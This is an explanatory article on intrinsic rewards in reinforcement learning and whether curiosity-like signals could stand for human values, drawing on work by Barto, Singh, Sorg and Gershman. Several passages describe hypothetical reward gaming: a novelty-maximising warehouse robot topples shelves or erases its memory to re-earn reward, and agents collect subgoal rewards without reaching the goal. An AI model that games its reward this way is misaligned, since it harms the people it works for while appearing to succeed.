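# Intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning and whether intrinsic rewards can stand for what people value

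## Reward, value and aims in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward signal, and over time it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Designers usually tie the number to a task, such as points in a video game or the distance a robot walks. Some researchers tie it instead to features of the activity or of the learning itself: how new a situation is, how wrong the program's predictions were, how quickly they are improving, or how much the program can change in its surroundings. They call these signals intrinsic rewards, after the psychological term intrinsic motivation. The early examples that Barto (2012) gives in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* include Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM, which used rules of thumb about "interestingness"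 to direct its search, and the work of Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton in 1991.

Most of this research aims to help machines learn. But people explore, play and practise without being paid to, and curiosity and mastery seem to be part of what makes a life go well. One might therefore also hope that a machine built to pursue curiosity or mastery would be pursuing something people care about, without anyone having to list human values for it. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what a reward is and what it does in the machine.

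### States, actions and return

The learning program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of the environment's current condition, and selects an action. The environment then moves to a new state and delivers a reward signal. The agent's rule for selecting actions is its policy. The reward function maps states, or states and actions, to reward signals.

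Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. In *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) define a Markov decision process by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, a discount factor (explained below) and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

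Barto uses the term "critic" for the part of the environment that computes the reward signal. He warns against picturing the agent as a whole animal or robot. The agent is only the component that learns from reward, so a robot's battery gauge and critic are both part of the agent's environment, even though they sit inside the robot.

Reinforcement learning theory takes the reward function as given. Barto points out that a well-posed problem requires only a bounded function from states (or states and actions) to numbers. Researchers can therefore use an intrinsic reward in an ordinary learning algorithm without changing the algorithm. For the same reason, they cannot use the mathematics to determine whether a given reward is worth pursuing.

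What the agent maximises is a total over time, the return. In its most common form, the return from time t is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where each R is a reward signal and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. If γ is below 1, the sum stays finite even when the rewards go on for ever. Since chance usually affects what happens, the agent's objective is the expected return, the average over the possible futures.

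Take a wheeled robot that carries parcels through a warehouse, moving from one bay of the floor to the next. It holds a parcel and stands three moves from the dispatch desk. The first two moves each cost 1 unit for battery use, and the third delivers the parcel, pays 10 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9 the return is

−1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

Suppose the robot could instead drop the parcel in a nearby bin for an immediate reward of 5. Delivery has the higher return, so a robot that maximises return delivers. With γ = 0.5, though, delivery is worth only −1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 1, so the robot uses the bin. The discount factor therefore affects what the robot does, although designers often choose it for mathematical convenience.

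### Value functions and secondary reward

A value function is the agent's learned estimate of the total future reward it can expect from a situation. For the delivery run, the correct values are 6.2 at the starting bay, 8 after one move and 10 after two. Each equals the next reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next bay. For example, 8 = −1 + 0.9 × 10.

The agent has to learn these numbers from experience, and one common method, temporal-difference learning, uses the same relation. After every move, the agent shifts its estimate for the bay it has just left towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the bay it has reached. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. On the first delivery, the estimate for the last bay before the desk rises from 0 to 5. On the second trip, the robot leaves the middle bay, receives a reward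 of −1 and reaches a bay with an estimate of 5, so the middle bay's estimate shifts towards −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. Over many trips, the effect of the reward of 10 spreads back along the route until the estimates settle at 6.2, 8 and 10.

Learned values let an agent learn before the final reward arrives. In the "adaptive critic" methods that Barto describes, a rise in predicted return acts as a reward and strengthens the action that produced it. He compares this with secondary reinforcement in animals, where a stimulus that has regularly preceded a primary reward such as food becomes rewarding itself. Secondary reward fades unless the pairing with the primary reward recurs. Barto and his colleagues write their intrinsic rewards into the primary reward function, alongside the agent's other rewards, so these do not depend on any such pairing.

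"Value" in this technical sense is only a prediction of reward. If a reward function rewards breaking crates, the learned value function will assign a high number to a room full of fragile crates.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic

Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define intrinsic motivation as doing something because the activity is itself interesting or enjoyable, and extrinsic motivation as doing something because it leads to an outcome separable from the activity, such as a good grade or a parent's approval.

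Extrinsically motivated behavior can be voluntary. In one of Ryan and Deci's examples, a student does her homework because she believes it will serve her chosen career. She endorses the work wholeheartedly, but her motivation is still extrinsic. Intrinsically motivated behavior need not be worthwhile, since a person can play slot machines purely for pleasure. Philosophers say a thing has intrinsic value when it is good for its own sake, whether or not anyone does it for its own sake.

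In reinforcement learning, an extrinsic reward is given for an outcome recognised as useful, such as food, a game score or a finished task. An intrinsic reward is given for features of the activity or of the agent's own learning, such as novelty, progress or control, though Barto argues that there is no sharp boundary between the two. Aubret and colleagues add that the distinction depends on why an agent acts, not on where the reward arises. For example, a robot's reward for a full battery is extrinsic even though the battery is inside the robot.

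They also note that an extrinsic reward function does not depend on the agent's earlier experience. The warehouse robot's tenth parcel earns the same 10 as its first. A novelty reward does depend on experience, because a bay is no longer new once the robot has visited it. To fit a novelty reward strictly into a Markov decision process, a designer has to include the robot's past visits in the state, along with its position.

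### Three roles for one signal

Suppose now that the robot earns a reward whenever it enters a bay for the first time. The effect on the robot depends on the role the designer gives this reward, and so does how much it matters if novelty is the wrong thing to reward.

An intrinsic reward may be an aid to exploration that the designer later drops. Many tasks have sparse rewards, which arrive only after a long and exact sequence of actions. Aubret and colleagues give the example of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, long a standard test. The player moves between rooms collecting keys and torches, and the score rises only when the player finds an object or reaches a room's exit. An agent that explores by adding random variation to its actions almost never gets that far, so it has no reward to learn from. A warehouse robot that starts empty-handed and earns reward only for deliveries has much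 the same problem. If it is also rewarded for visiting new bays, it covers the floor and comes across parcels and the delivery desk. Once deliveries have become common, the designer sets the novelty reward to zero and trains on deliveries alone. Any mismatch between novelty and what the warehouse's owner wants then mostly wastes training time, and perhaps damages some stock. Habits from the novelty phase can survive in situations that the later training never covered, but the owner still judges the finished robot by its deliveries.

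The designer may instead keep novelty permanently, as one term in a weighted sum:

total reward = task reward + β × novelty reward

There can be good reason to reward a robot for entering new bays, because stock moves about and a robot that keeps looking will notice. The weight β then sets how much a new bay is worth relative to a delivered parcel, and its effects are easy to misjudge. Suppose the robot from the earlier example is carrying a parcel three familiar moves from the desk, where the return is 6.2. Next to it is a bay it has never entered, which is also three familiar moves from the desk. Entering that bay earns β, incurs a battery penalty of 1 and delays the delivery by one step, for a return of β − 1 + 0.9 × 6.2, or β + 4.58. The detour therefore gives a higher return whenever β exceeds 1.62. At β = 1 the robot goes straight to the desk. At β = 2 it takes the detour, and it will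 take another if an equally convenient new bay adjoins the first. A designer who raised β from 1 to 2 to encourage a little more exploration would have built a robot that puts off deliveries for as long as such bays remain. The threshold of 1.62 follows from the discount factor, the battery penalty and the reward for a parcel, so the designer may never have chosen it deliberately.

In the last case, novelty is the final aim. The reward function contains only novelty, and the people who run the robot accept seeking it as the robot's purpose. The robot now delivers a parcel only by accident, and it can earn no more reward once it has visited every bay. If the designer measures novelty by camera images instead of bays, the robot can keep earning reward, because a toppled shelf makes a new image. Deliveries lost through such damage don't reduce its reward, as they would if the reward were a weighted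 sum of novelty and deliveries.

A formula alone does not show whether a signal is an aid or the final aim. Researchers may train an agent only on novelty for a long time to give it skills for later tasks, and Aubret and colleagues name easier learning of new tasks as one of the main benefits of intrinsic motivation. Novelty is still an aid in that case, because the later tasks set the standard of success. It becomes the final aim when people intend to leave it in place with no further standard for correcting what the agent does.

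### Value targets

In this report, "value target" always means the final aim that a system's makers intend it to pursue, which stands for what people care about. Reinforcement learning also uses the phrase in a technical sense, unrelated to human values, for the number to which an algorithm fits a value function. The 3.5 towards which the middle bay's estimate moved is an example.

Nobody can write what people care about directly into a reward function, so a designer has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that the machine optimises instead. An intrinsic reward used as the value target is a proxy for a great deal of what people care about. Whether it could work depends on how well it matches what they care about and whether the match holds once a machine optimises it.

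A reward for novelty can fail from the outset to match what people value. People value many things that are not new, such as an old friendship or a house they have lived in for years, and a count of new bays or new images leaves these out. A richer signal than novelty might match better, but how much better depends on what people care about.

A measure that matches what people value may stop matching it once an agent is trained to maximise that measure. Suppose observers watch a hundred untrained robots wander about the warehouse and find that those which enter more bays also recover more missing parcels. The number of bays entered then looks like a sensible measure of a robot's usefulness. But a robot trained to maximise that number rolls past the parcels, because picking one up takes a move it could have used to enter another bay. The correlation held for the ways untrained robots happen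 to behave, and training produced behaviour outside that range. Similarly, ordinary chess players who capture more pieces tend to win more often, yet a program rewarded for captures can learn to take pieces and lose the game. Aubret and colleagues report the same sort of trouble with the extra rewards that designers add by hand to speed up learning, which often contain unexpected errors. Those designers had one well-defined task in mind, whereas a value target has to cover something much larger and vaguer.

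A mismatch between an intrinsic reward and what people value is worse when a machine maximises the reward than when it aims for a fixed level. Barto contrasts looking for a particular web site, which ends when one finds it, with looking for the best-tasting wine, which in principle continues until one has tried them all. Reinforcement learning is the second kind of search. A robot that sought only a moderate amount of novelty could stop when it had enough, but one that maximises novelty has reason to seek out unusual circumstances that yield a little more. Nobody has yet checked whether novelty and usefulness still go together in those circumstances.

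## Barto's account of intrinsic and extrinsic reward

Unlike the warehouse robot's novelty reward, the rewards that lead a small child to pick things up, shake them and throw them have no designer. Barto's 2013 chapter is about where such rewards come from and how they differ from rewards like food. He concludes that the difference is one of degree. A reward is more intrinsic the less directly the behaviour it encourages serves some further success, which in animals is reproduction. On this view, a reward for curiosity is good because of what curiosity leads to, so anyone who wants to make curiosity a machine's final aim needs a different argument.

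### The critic inside the organism

Barto thinks reinforcement learning can represent intrinsic as well as extrinsic motivation. Many people believe it can represent only extrinsic motivation because the standard diagram shows reward reaching the agent from its environment, but he thinks they misread the diagram. The agent is only the learning component, so its environment includes the rest of the organism. He redraws the diagram with an external environment, which is the world beyond the organism, and an internal environment, which contains the critic and everything else inside the organism except the learning component.

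When a thirsty animal comes to a stream, its senses carry information about the water into the internal environment, where the critic combines it with the condition of the body and issues a reward signal. The agent receives this signal and the current state, but not the water itself, and makes a decision, which the muscles turn into movement. Barto follows the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz in distinguishing "rewards", the objects and events that an animal comes back for, from "reward signals", which certain neurons in the brain produce. Every reward signal arises inside the organism or, as Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) put it in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, "all rewards are internal".

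Reward signals can't all be sorted into extrinsic ones triggered by outside events and intrinsic ones triggered by the organism's own activity, because some depend on both. The distinction fits a pat on the head, which comes from outside, and the recall of a memory, which can be rewarding without any outside event. But food, the standard extrinsic reward, is rewarding only to the extent that the animal is hungry, and curiosity usually depends on something outside the animal, as when a monkey absorbed in a mechanical puzzle gets part of its reward from the puzzle.

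The internal environment is especially important to intrinsic reward because it contains the organism's memories and expectations, as well as its blood sugar and hormones. An event is novel or surprising only in relation to those memories and expectations. A designer can also make a robot's reward depend on the predictions of the robot's own model, or on its current policy or value function. This requires no extension of the theory, because these quantities can count as part of the state.

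Barto adds that the agent cannot fully control its own rewards, since their source lies outside it. In a real robot, this is true only as far as the design enforces it. For example, if a warehouse robot is rewarded for visiting bays it does not remember, and it can erase its memory, it can earn the reward for every bay again.

### Why bodily needs do not explain exploration

In the 1940s and early 1950s the American psychologist Clark Hull tried to derive all motivation from bodily needs. In his theory, a deficit such as a lack of water produces a drive that makes the animal active. When the animal does something that shrinks the deficit, the reduction of the drive acts as a reward and strengthens that behaviour. Things that regularly precede such a reduction become secondary rewards. Hull modelled the theory on homeostasis, the processes that return body temperature and similar quantities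 to a safe range after a disturbance. Robot designers still use the idea when they write programs that monitor battery charge or temperature and turn each return towards the safe range into a reward signal.

Barto collects findings that don't fit this theory. Animals eagerly eat food that meets no bodily need, and well-fed animals will work for electrical stimulation of the brain. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats will cross a painful electrified grid to reach somewhere new. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow and two colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a complex mechanical puzzle. Over many hours the monkeys learned to unlatch it without error, although nobody gave them food or water for doing so.

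A follower of Hull could reply that exploring and handling things had become secondary rewards, perhaps because the animals had often found food that way. This is doubtful because children explore very soon after birth, before exploration could have preceded many meals. Exploration also stays rewarding when it no longer leads to food, whereas secondary rewards fade. Psychologists on both sides accepted that exploration helps animals survive, but they disagreed over whether each animal learns to find it rewarding or inherits that tendency, and the evidence favours inheritance.

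The easiest way to repair Hull's theory was to add more drives. Harlow and his colleagues proposed a manipulation drive, and other psychologists proposed an activity drive after finding that animals would learn for the chance to run in a wheel. Robert White objected in 1959 that these were drives in name only, because no bodily deficit causes them and no act like eating ends them. An exploring animal also often seeks out novelty, which increases the supposed drive, but in Hull's theory only a decrease in drive can be a reward. White instead grouped exploring, handling and playing together as ways of gaining competence, by which he meant dealing effectively with one's surroundings.

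Other theorists tried to say which experiences attract an animal that has no pressing need. Barto describes an experiment, published in 1957, in which Dember, Earl and Paradise built a runway in the shape of a figure eight. The walls of one loop had horizontal black and white stripes, which look much the same to a rat as it runs past. The other loop had vertical stripes, which change constantly as the rat runs and so make a more complex sight. The experimenters put in one rat at a time and recorded how long it spent in each loop. Rats that at first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, while rats that at first preferred the vertical stripes rarely switched. To rule out an effect specific to vertical lines, the experimenters also paired horizontal stripes with plain white or plain black walls, and the rats shifted towards the horizontal stripes.

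Dember and Earl explained the result by proposing that an animal gets used to a certain level of complexity. More of the same bores it, something slightly more complex interests it, and something far more complex confuses or frightens it. They called the most attractive level the pacer. As the animal gets to know a stimulus, the stimulus becomes simpler for it, so the pacer moves up and the animal looks for something more complex. The best evidence for this theory is that rats did not switch back to the simpler loop. If they had only been bored with the familiar, they would have switched in both directions.

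Psychologists call theories of this type optimal-level theories. Another influential example is Daniel Berlyne's theory, in which novelty is most pleasant at a moderate level and unpleasant beyond it. A designer can easily build such a preference into reinforcement learning by writing a reward function that is highest for things a little more complex than those the agent already knows. An agent that maximises this reward has to move on whenever it has learned what is in front of it, so it never comes to rest as a fed animal does in Hull's theory.

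### A continuum ordered by directness

If animals inherit rewards for exploring, then exploring probably helped their ancestors to reproduce. Barto therefore argues that evolution produced the rewards for eating and exploring for the same reason, and that they differ in how the behaviour leads to offspring. Eating does so by a short and fairly reliable path, while the path from exploring is long, complicated and uncertain. He proposes that rewards lie on a continuum according to how directly the behaviour leads to offspring, with what people call extrinsic rewards towards the direct end, what they call intrinsic rewards towards the indirect end, and no natural place to draw a line.

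Barto compares inherited rewards with learned ones. A program that learns backgammon comes to value early moves that prepare a much later advance, because such moves have tended to precede wins. Play became rewarding to animals in a loosely similar way, because it tended to precede reproductive success, but this took many generations instead of one life.

Evolution and learning pick up different regularities. Animals can inherit a reward for approaching the kind of place where food has always grown, but each animal has to learn where food is growing this year. If an animal's surroundings include its own body, their most constant part is its internal environment, which changes little from one generation to the next. Barto uses this to explain why typical intrinsic rewards depend so heavily on memory and expectation. For example, a reward for whatever is new to the animal can work in almost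 any habitat.

Eating is easy to place on the continuum and falls near the extrinsic end, as it should. But its link to reproduction is imperfect, since animals will eat tasty food that doesn't benefit them. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) go further and remark that, in a strict sense, every primary reward is intrinsic. Sex is more directly related to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it.

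Play falls well towards the intrinsic end of the continuum. A young animal that wrestles with its siblings may become better at fighting or escaping, which may later help it to leave offspring, but most bouts of play make no visible difference. Berlyne defined play as behaviour with no biological function that we can clearly recognise. The continuum allows for play to have a function and explains why that function is hard to see.

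Barto's third case is basic research. In a 1945 report to the American president, the engineer Vannevar Bush argued that scientists do basic research with no practical end in mind, but that industry would stagnate without it. Barto suggests that basic research resembles intrinsically motivated behaviour and applied research resembles extrinsically motivated behaviour. He adds that an observer could rarely tell them apart by watching the work. A chemist measuring how a protein folds might be doing either, and only the wider context would show which. Success here means practical use, whereas for eating and play it meant reproduction. Placing an activity on the continuum therefore requires specifying a measure of success, since the same activity can be intrinsic by one measure and extrinsic by another.

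The continuum doesn't quite match the psychologists' definition, which is based on interest and enjoyment. Someone who eats cake purely for the taste is intrinsically motivated by that definition, yet the reward for sweet food is near the extrinsic end of Barto's continuum. He accepts the psychologists' definition as adequate for most purposes and offers the continuum to explain why nobody has made the definition precise. The continuum is better read as a theory of where the rewards come from than of what it is like to act on them.

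### Choosing a reward function by its results

Singh and colleagues, with Barto among them, turned the evolutionary idea into a formula that applies to artificial agents:

r* = arg max (r ∈ R) 𝔼[F(h)], where E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

R is a set of candidate reward functions. The designer builds one of them, r, into a learning agent, A. The agent spends its lifetime in an environment E, drawn at random from P, a distribution over the environments in which the agent ought to do well. It learns from r throughout, producing a history h of everything it observed and did. The fitness function F scores the whole history. 𝔼 stands for the average over many such lifetimes, and r*, the optimal reward function, is the candidate with the highest average score.

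In the warehouse, F might be the number of parcels a robot delivers in its first month, P a range of floor plans, and R a set of weighted sums with different values of β for novelty. The formula then selects the β whose robots deliver the most parcels. F doesn't include novelty, so if the best β is above zero, it is because seeking new bays helps a robot deliver more parcels while it is still learning its way around.

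One candidate in R, the fitness-based reward function, translates fitness into reward as directly as possible. If fitness is the number of children an animal has, this function might give 1 for each birth and 0 for everything else. Because R includes this function, r* can never do worse than the fitness-based reward. Whether r* does better depends on the agent and the environments.

The 2009 paper reported the first experiment in this framework. An agent lived for 75,000 time steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended on hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst.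 Every function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst, and performance fell quickly as the penalty moved away from 0.04 in either direction. Some functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agents drank and neglected to eat. Singh and colleagues specified only the measure of fitness, and the search produced something like the reward animals ordinarily get from drinking.

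### Boxes and worms

The 2010 paper reports two experiments that test whether intrinsic rewards would emerge in the same way. The first uses a 6 × 6 grid, which barriers divide into four rooms with gaps between them. Two boxes sit in two of the four corners and stay there for an agent's whole life. Each of the six possible placements is a different environment. The agent can move, open a box or eat. A closed box contains food, but once the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one time step and then the food escapes, so the agent has to eat immediately. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. A meal leaves the agent full for one step. Fitness is the number of meals in a lifetime.

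The agent used Q-learning, a method that estimates the expected return of each action in each state, with a discount factor of 0.99. The candidate reward functions assigned values between −1 and 1 based on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open, half-open or closed. Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 of them under two conditions. In the first, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and the boxes held food throughout. In the second, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, a kind of childhood in which nothing the agent did could raise its fitness.

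In both conditions, the best reward function led to more meals than the best fitness-based one, which depended only on whether the agent was full or hungry. When the boxes started out empty, the best function gave 0.5 for being full with both boxes open, 0.3 for being full with one open, −0.01 for being hungry with a box half-open, and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. The agent was hungry nearly all the time, and opening a box, even an empty one, brought a better reward than anything else it could do while hungry. It therefore spent the first half of its life opening boxes and learned the way to them, so it was ready to eat when food appeared. When there was food from the start, the best function gave a hungry agent a positive reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box.

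The agent also learned to run back and forth between the boxes. An open box closes after ten steps on average, and the average walk between boxes is shorter, so an agent that moves between them eats more than one that waits. Agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed beside one box. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even longer than the agent with the best one, but ate less because they moved on without stopping for the food. As with the warehouse robot's β, too much reward for the intermediate activity lowers fitness.

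A reward that depends only on hunger can also produce exploration, even without rewarding the agent for playing with boxes. The best fitness-based reward function gave hunger a small negative value, and it did far better than one that gave hunger zero. The learning algorithm started the agent's value estimates close to 0, so when an action didn't lead to food, its estimate fell below those of untried actions, and the agent kept trying new ones.

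The second experiment showed a larger effect than the first, in a smaller world. The grid has 3 × 3 squares and three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the agent cannot see it until it reaches the end of that corridor. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The agent builds a model of its surroundings and plans with it, but it treats what it senses at each moment as the complete state, so it cannot take account of which corridors it has just checked.

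Candidate reward functions were weighted sums of two features:

r = β_F × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The second feature is 0.5 if that was two steps ago and 0.99 if it was a hundred steps ago. A positive β_c therefore rewards the agent for actions it has not taken there recently.

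| Reward function | β_F | β_c | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did worse than one that moved at random. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, and in most environments it got stuck. With the best reward function, the agent ate almost seven times as many worms as it would have by moving at random. That function gives recency almost seven times the weight of eating, even though fitness consists only of eating. So a good reward function can look very different from the fitness measure used to select it. Someone who saw only the weights would conclude that this agent's purpose was to vary its actions.

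Singh and colleagues contrast rewards like this with shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The influence of a shaping reward disappears as the agent learns. The foraging agent needs the recency reward permanently because it can never remember where it has looked.

### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

If intrinsic rewards help because the agent is limited, they should help less as its limits ease. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) test this prediction in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They distinguish the designer's goals from the goals the designer gives the agent, and argue that the two should often differ when the agent's computing power, memory or learning method is limited.

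Their clearest experiment uses the worm corridors again, but this time the agent can see the worm and is limited by how many moves ahead it can plan. From the worst position, it needs to look eight moves ahead to find any reward for eating. An agent that plans only three moves ahead often finds no reward within range and moves at random. If it is also rewarded for actions it has not taken lately, it explores systematically until the worm comes within range. The researchers found the best reward function for each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the agent doesn't plan, so no reward function can help. At depth 8 and above, a reward for worms alone worked as well as any other reward function. At depths in between, adding the reward for actions not taken lately helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning at least two more moves ahead.

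Three further experiments limited the agent's senses or its model of the world. In the first, the agent again could not see the worm from a distance. In the second, a room replaced the corridors, and the agent's location sensor could not tell apart two dark squares in it. In the third, a fan blew the agent away from the worm in a way that its model could not represent. The researchers compared each agent with a stronger reference agent. For the hidden worm, the reference agent kept track of the places it had checked. In the other two worlds, it was the best of the agents that avoided the squares the model could not handle.

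| Worms eaten per step | Random | Reward for worms only | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the last two worlds, the candidate rewards included the agent's recent model error, which measures how poorly it had been predicting what would happen. The best reward functions gave this error a strongly negative weight, −0.963 for the dark room and −0.975 for the fan. The agents took longer routes that avoided the places they could not model. A reward for surprise would give the error a positive weight and would tend to draw the same agents into the dark room. The agents also earned a small reward for actions they had rarely tried, without which they would have had little reason to build a model. Whether an agent should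 seek or avoid what it cannot predict therefore depends on whether it can learn to predict it.

The rewards carried over between the two worlds reasonably well. The function tuned for the dark room scored 0.0782 in the world with the fan, against 0.0806 for the function tuned for that world, and a version with rounded weights did well in both. This is only modest evidence that one reward can suit several environments, because the researchers built both worlds and gave them the same kind of difficulty. They also tested a task that other people had devised, the acrobot, a simulated two-part arm that has to swing its tip above a line. The designer's goal was to do this in as few steps as possible. An extra reward for the height of the tip helped the agent learn at every level of detail in its value function except the coarsest.

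Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's own. The reference agent in the hidden-worm world supports this conjecture, since it explored better than the agent with the recency reward even though its own reward had no recency term. It checked corridors because that was how to find worms. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about people. In their analysis, an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best, in evolutionary terms, by trying only to maximise the number of its descendants. Valuing eating and sex directly helps only when the agent lacks that understanding.

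### The standard behind the reward

In this framework, the reward function guides the agent, and the designer uses the fitness function to choose which reward function to install. *Strong Mitigation*, a later paper by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, calls this choice the optimal reward problem. Opening boxes was included in the reward function because it led to meals, and varying one's actions was included because it led to worms. These results neither support nor refute the proposal that play or curiosity should itself be the standard for judging reward functions, because the formula takes the fitness function as given.

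This argument supports an intrinsic reward only for a particular agent in a particular range of environments. The recency reward is excellent for an agent that cannot remember where it has looked, but pointless for one that can see the worm and plan eight moves ahead. If the conjecture of Sorg and colleagues is right, the argument weakens as machines become more capable, though it never disappears, because every real machine has limits. It gives the least support to someone who hopes to make curiosity the final aim of a very capable machine.

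The framework is also hard to apply to human values in practice. Singh and colleagues could test 54,000 reward functions because counting meals on a simulated grid is easy. To serve what people care about, the fitness function would have to score whole histories by how good they were for people, and nobody knows how to write such a function. A designer who picks curiosity by hand avoids this problem but gives up the search that made the simulated rewards trustworthy. A standard textbook advises designers to use reward to tell a robot what to achieve and never how to achieve it, because agents often learn to collect the reward for a subgoal without reaching the goal. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for rewards that people write by hand. Their own reward functions could break the rule safely because an extensive search had checked each one against fitness.

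In people, an intrinsic reward that began as a means to reproduction can become something they care about for its own sake. Even if people enjoy learning because it helped their ancestors reproduce, an amateur astronomer doesn't study the stars in order to have descendants, and probably wouldn't stop on hearing that it won't lead to any. The evolutionary origin of curiosity therefore doesn't show that curiosity is merely useful. Nor does it show that curiosity is worth pursuing, because evolution also gave people cravings they would rather not have. The case for curiosity as a value target has to rest on what people care about now.

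Barto doubts that one principle could account for all intrinsic motivation, because the best reward function depends on the tasks an agent will face, though he expects some principles to apply widely. The simulations fit this view. Singh and colleagues found that the best reward function for the boxes rewarded opening them and the best one for the hidden worms rewarded variety, while the best ones Sorg and colleagues found for the dark room and the fan penalised poor predictions. Barto also cautions that a reward function is only part of what motivates an animal or a robot, since built-in behaviours matter too and an organism may pursue several competing objectives. If he is right, a designer who chose a single intrinsic signal as a value target would leave out much of curiosity and play, as well as everything else that people value.

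Barto nevertheless ends the chapter hopefully. He grants that intrinsically motivated machines may remind readers of science-fiction warnings about autonomous robots, but points out that people already depend on systems such as the power grid, which in his view are largely autonomous and not competent enough. He suggests that intrinsic motivations "carefully crafted to embody desirable standards" could help make such systems competent and improve human lives. He doesn't say what the standards are or how to build them in, but the phrase is consistent with the rest of his account, in which the designer starts with the standards and shapes the motivations to fit them.

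### Objectives that come from the agent

In Barto's account, a reward function comes from evolution or from a designer. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how an agent could produce its own objectives. He doubts any single objective, even reproductive fitness, accounts for all intelligence. He thinks the ability to invent new objectives may be an important part of human intelligence.

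Gershman describes an agent that chooses a goal, which is a state of its environment, and receives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. A higher-level decision process governs the choice. Its actions are choices of goal, and its state includes facts about the agent, such as what it has learned so far. Gershman calls this process's value function a subjective function because it depends on the agent's own condition. Two agents in the same place can rank the same goals differently if they have learned different things.

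The agent still needs a way to determine which goals rank high. Gershman notes that any subjective function is technically as good as any other, and he proposes five criteria he calls intuitive. The agent should cover a wide range of goals without cycling among a few, and it should widen that range efficiently. The function should reuse calculations the agent already makes, be hard for the agent to game by deceiving itself, and not depend on awkward choices about how to describe the state.

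His candidate is expected prediction error. The error concerns reward, unlike errors in predicting what the agent will sense. It comes from temporal-difference learning, where it is the difference between an updated and a previous estimate of return:

δₜ = R(sₜ) + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

V̂ is the agent's estimate of the value function for its chosen goal. The subjective function U is the discounted sum of the errors that lie ahead, on average:

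U(s) = 𝔼[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …] = V(s) − V̂(s)

The second equality holds if the estimate stays fixed while the agent adds up the errors, because the intermediate estimates cancel. For example, the first error contains +γV̂(s₁), and the second, once discounted, contains −γV̂(s₁). That leaves V, the true return of the agent's policy, minus the agent's estimate of it. If a goal's true value is 0.7 and the agent estimates 0.2, U is 0.5. Once the agent has mastered the goal and its estimate is correct, U is 0 and the goal loses its attraction. An impossible goal has a true value of 0, so it has no attraction either. The agent should therefore favour goals it can reach but has not yet learned to expect. It also gains nothing by deciding to find every state rewarding, because it would come to expect those rewards and the errors would vanish.

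Gershman connects this to how people get used to good fortune. Lottery winners are generally no happier than other people. In a gambling experiment, recent errors in predicting reward strongly predicted how happy people said they were at that moment. These findings fit his proposal, but they mainly show that attained goals lose their appeal, and are weaker evidence that people choose new goals by anything like this formula.

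Some outside standards remain. Gershman argues that real creatures don't find every state blissful because those that enjoyed falling off cliffs would not survive long. He wants agents to cover many goals because researchers think general intelligence requires it. His formula ranks goals only by how much better than expected the agent will do at them. It can therefore rank toppling shelves into new patterns as highly as recovering lost parcels for a warehouse robot that has mastered neither.

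## Curiosity as prediction error and as learning progress

Unlike Gershman's formula, most research on artificial curiosity bases the reward on the agent's errors in predicting what it will sense after an action. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) sort such systems into three groups. Some reward the error itself, some reward a fall in the error from one moment to the next, and some reward a fall in the error among similar situations. They argue that a robot in an ordinary room needs the third kind of reward, and they built a system that uses it.

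Researchers in developmental robotics try to make machines that learn as infants do. A robot that learned all its life would need thousands of skills, and nobody can write a separate reward function and a series of practice exercises for each. Infants learn without them, and often ignore the toy an adult has chosen and play with keys or a magazine. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi had proposed that the most rewarding challenges lie just above a person's current skill, an idea close to Berlyne's preference for moderate novelty. Neither said how to calculate the novelty or difficulty of a situation for a particular learner, but prediction error is one way to do it.

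### Rewarding error

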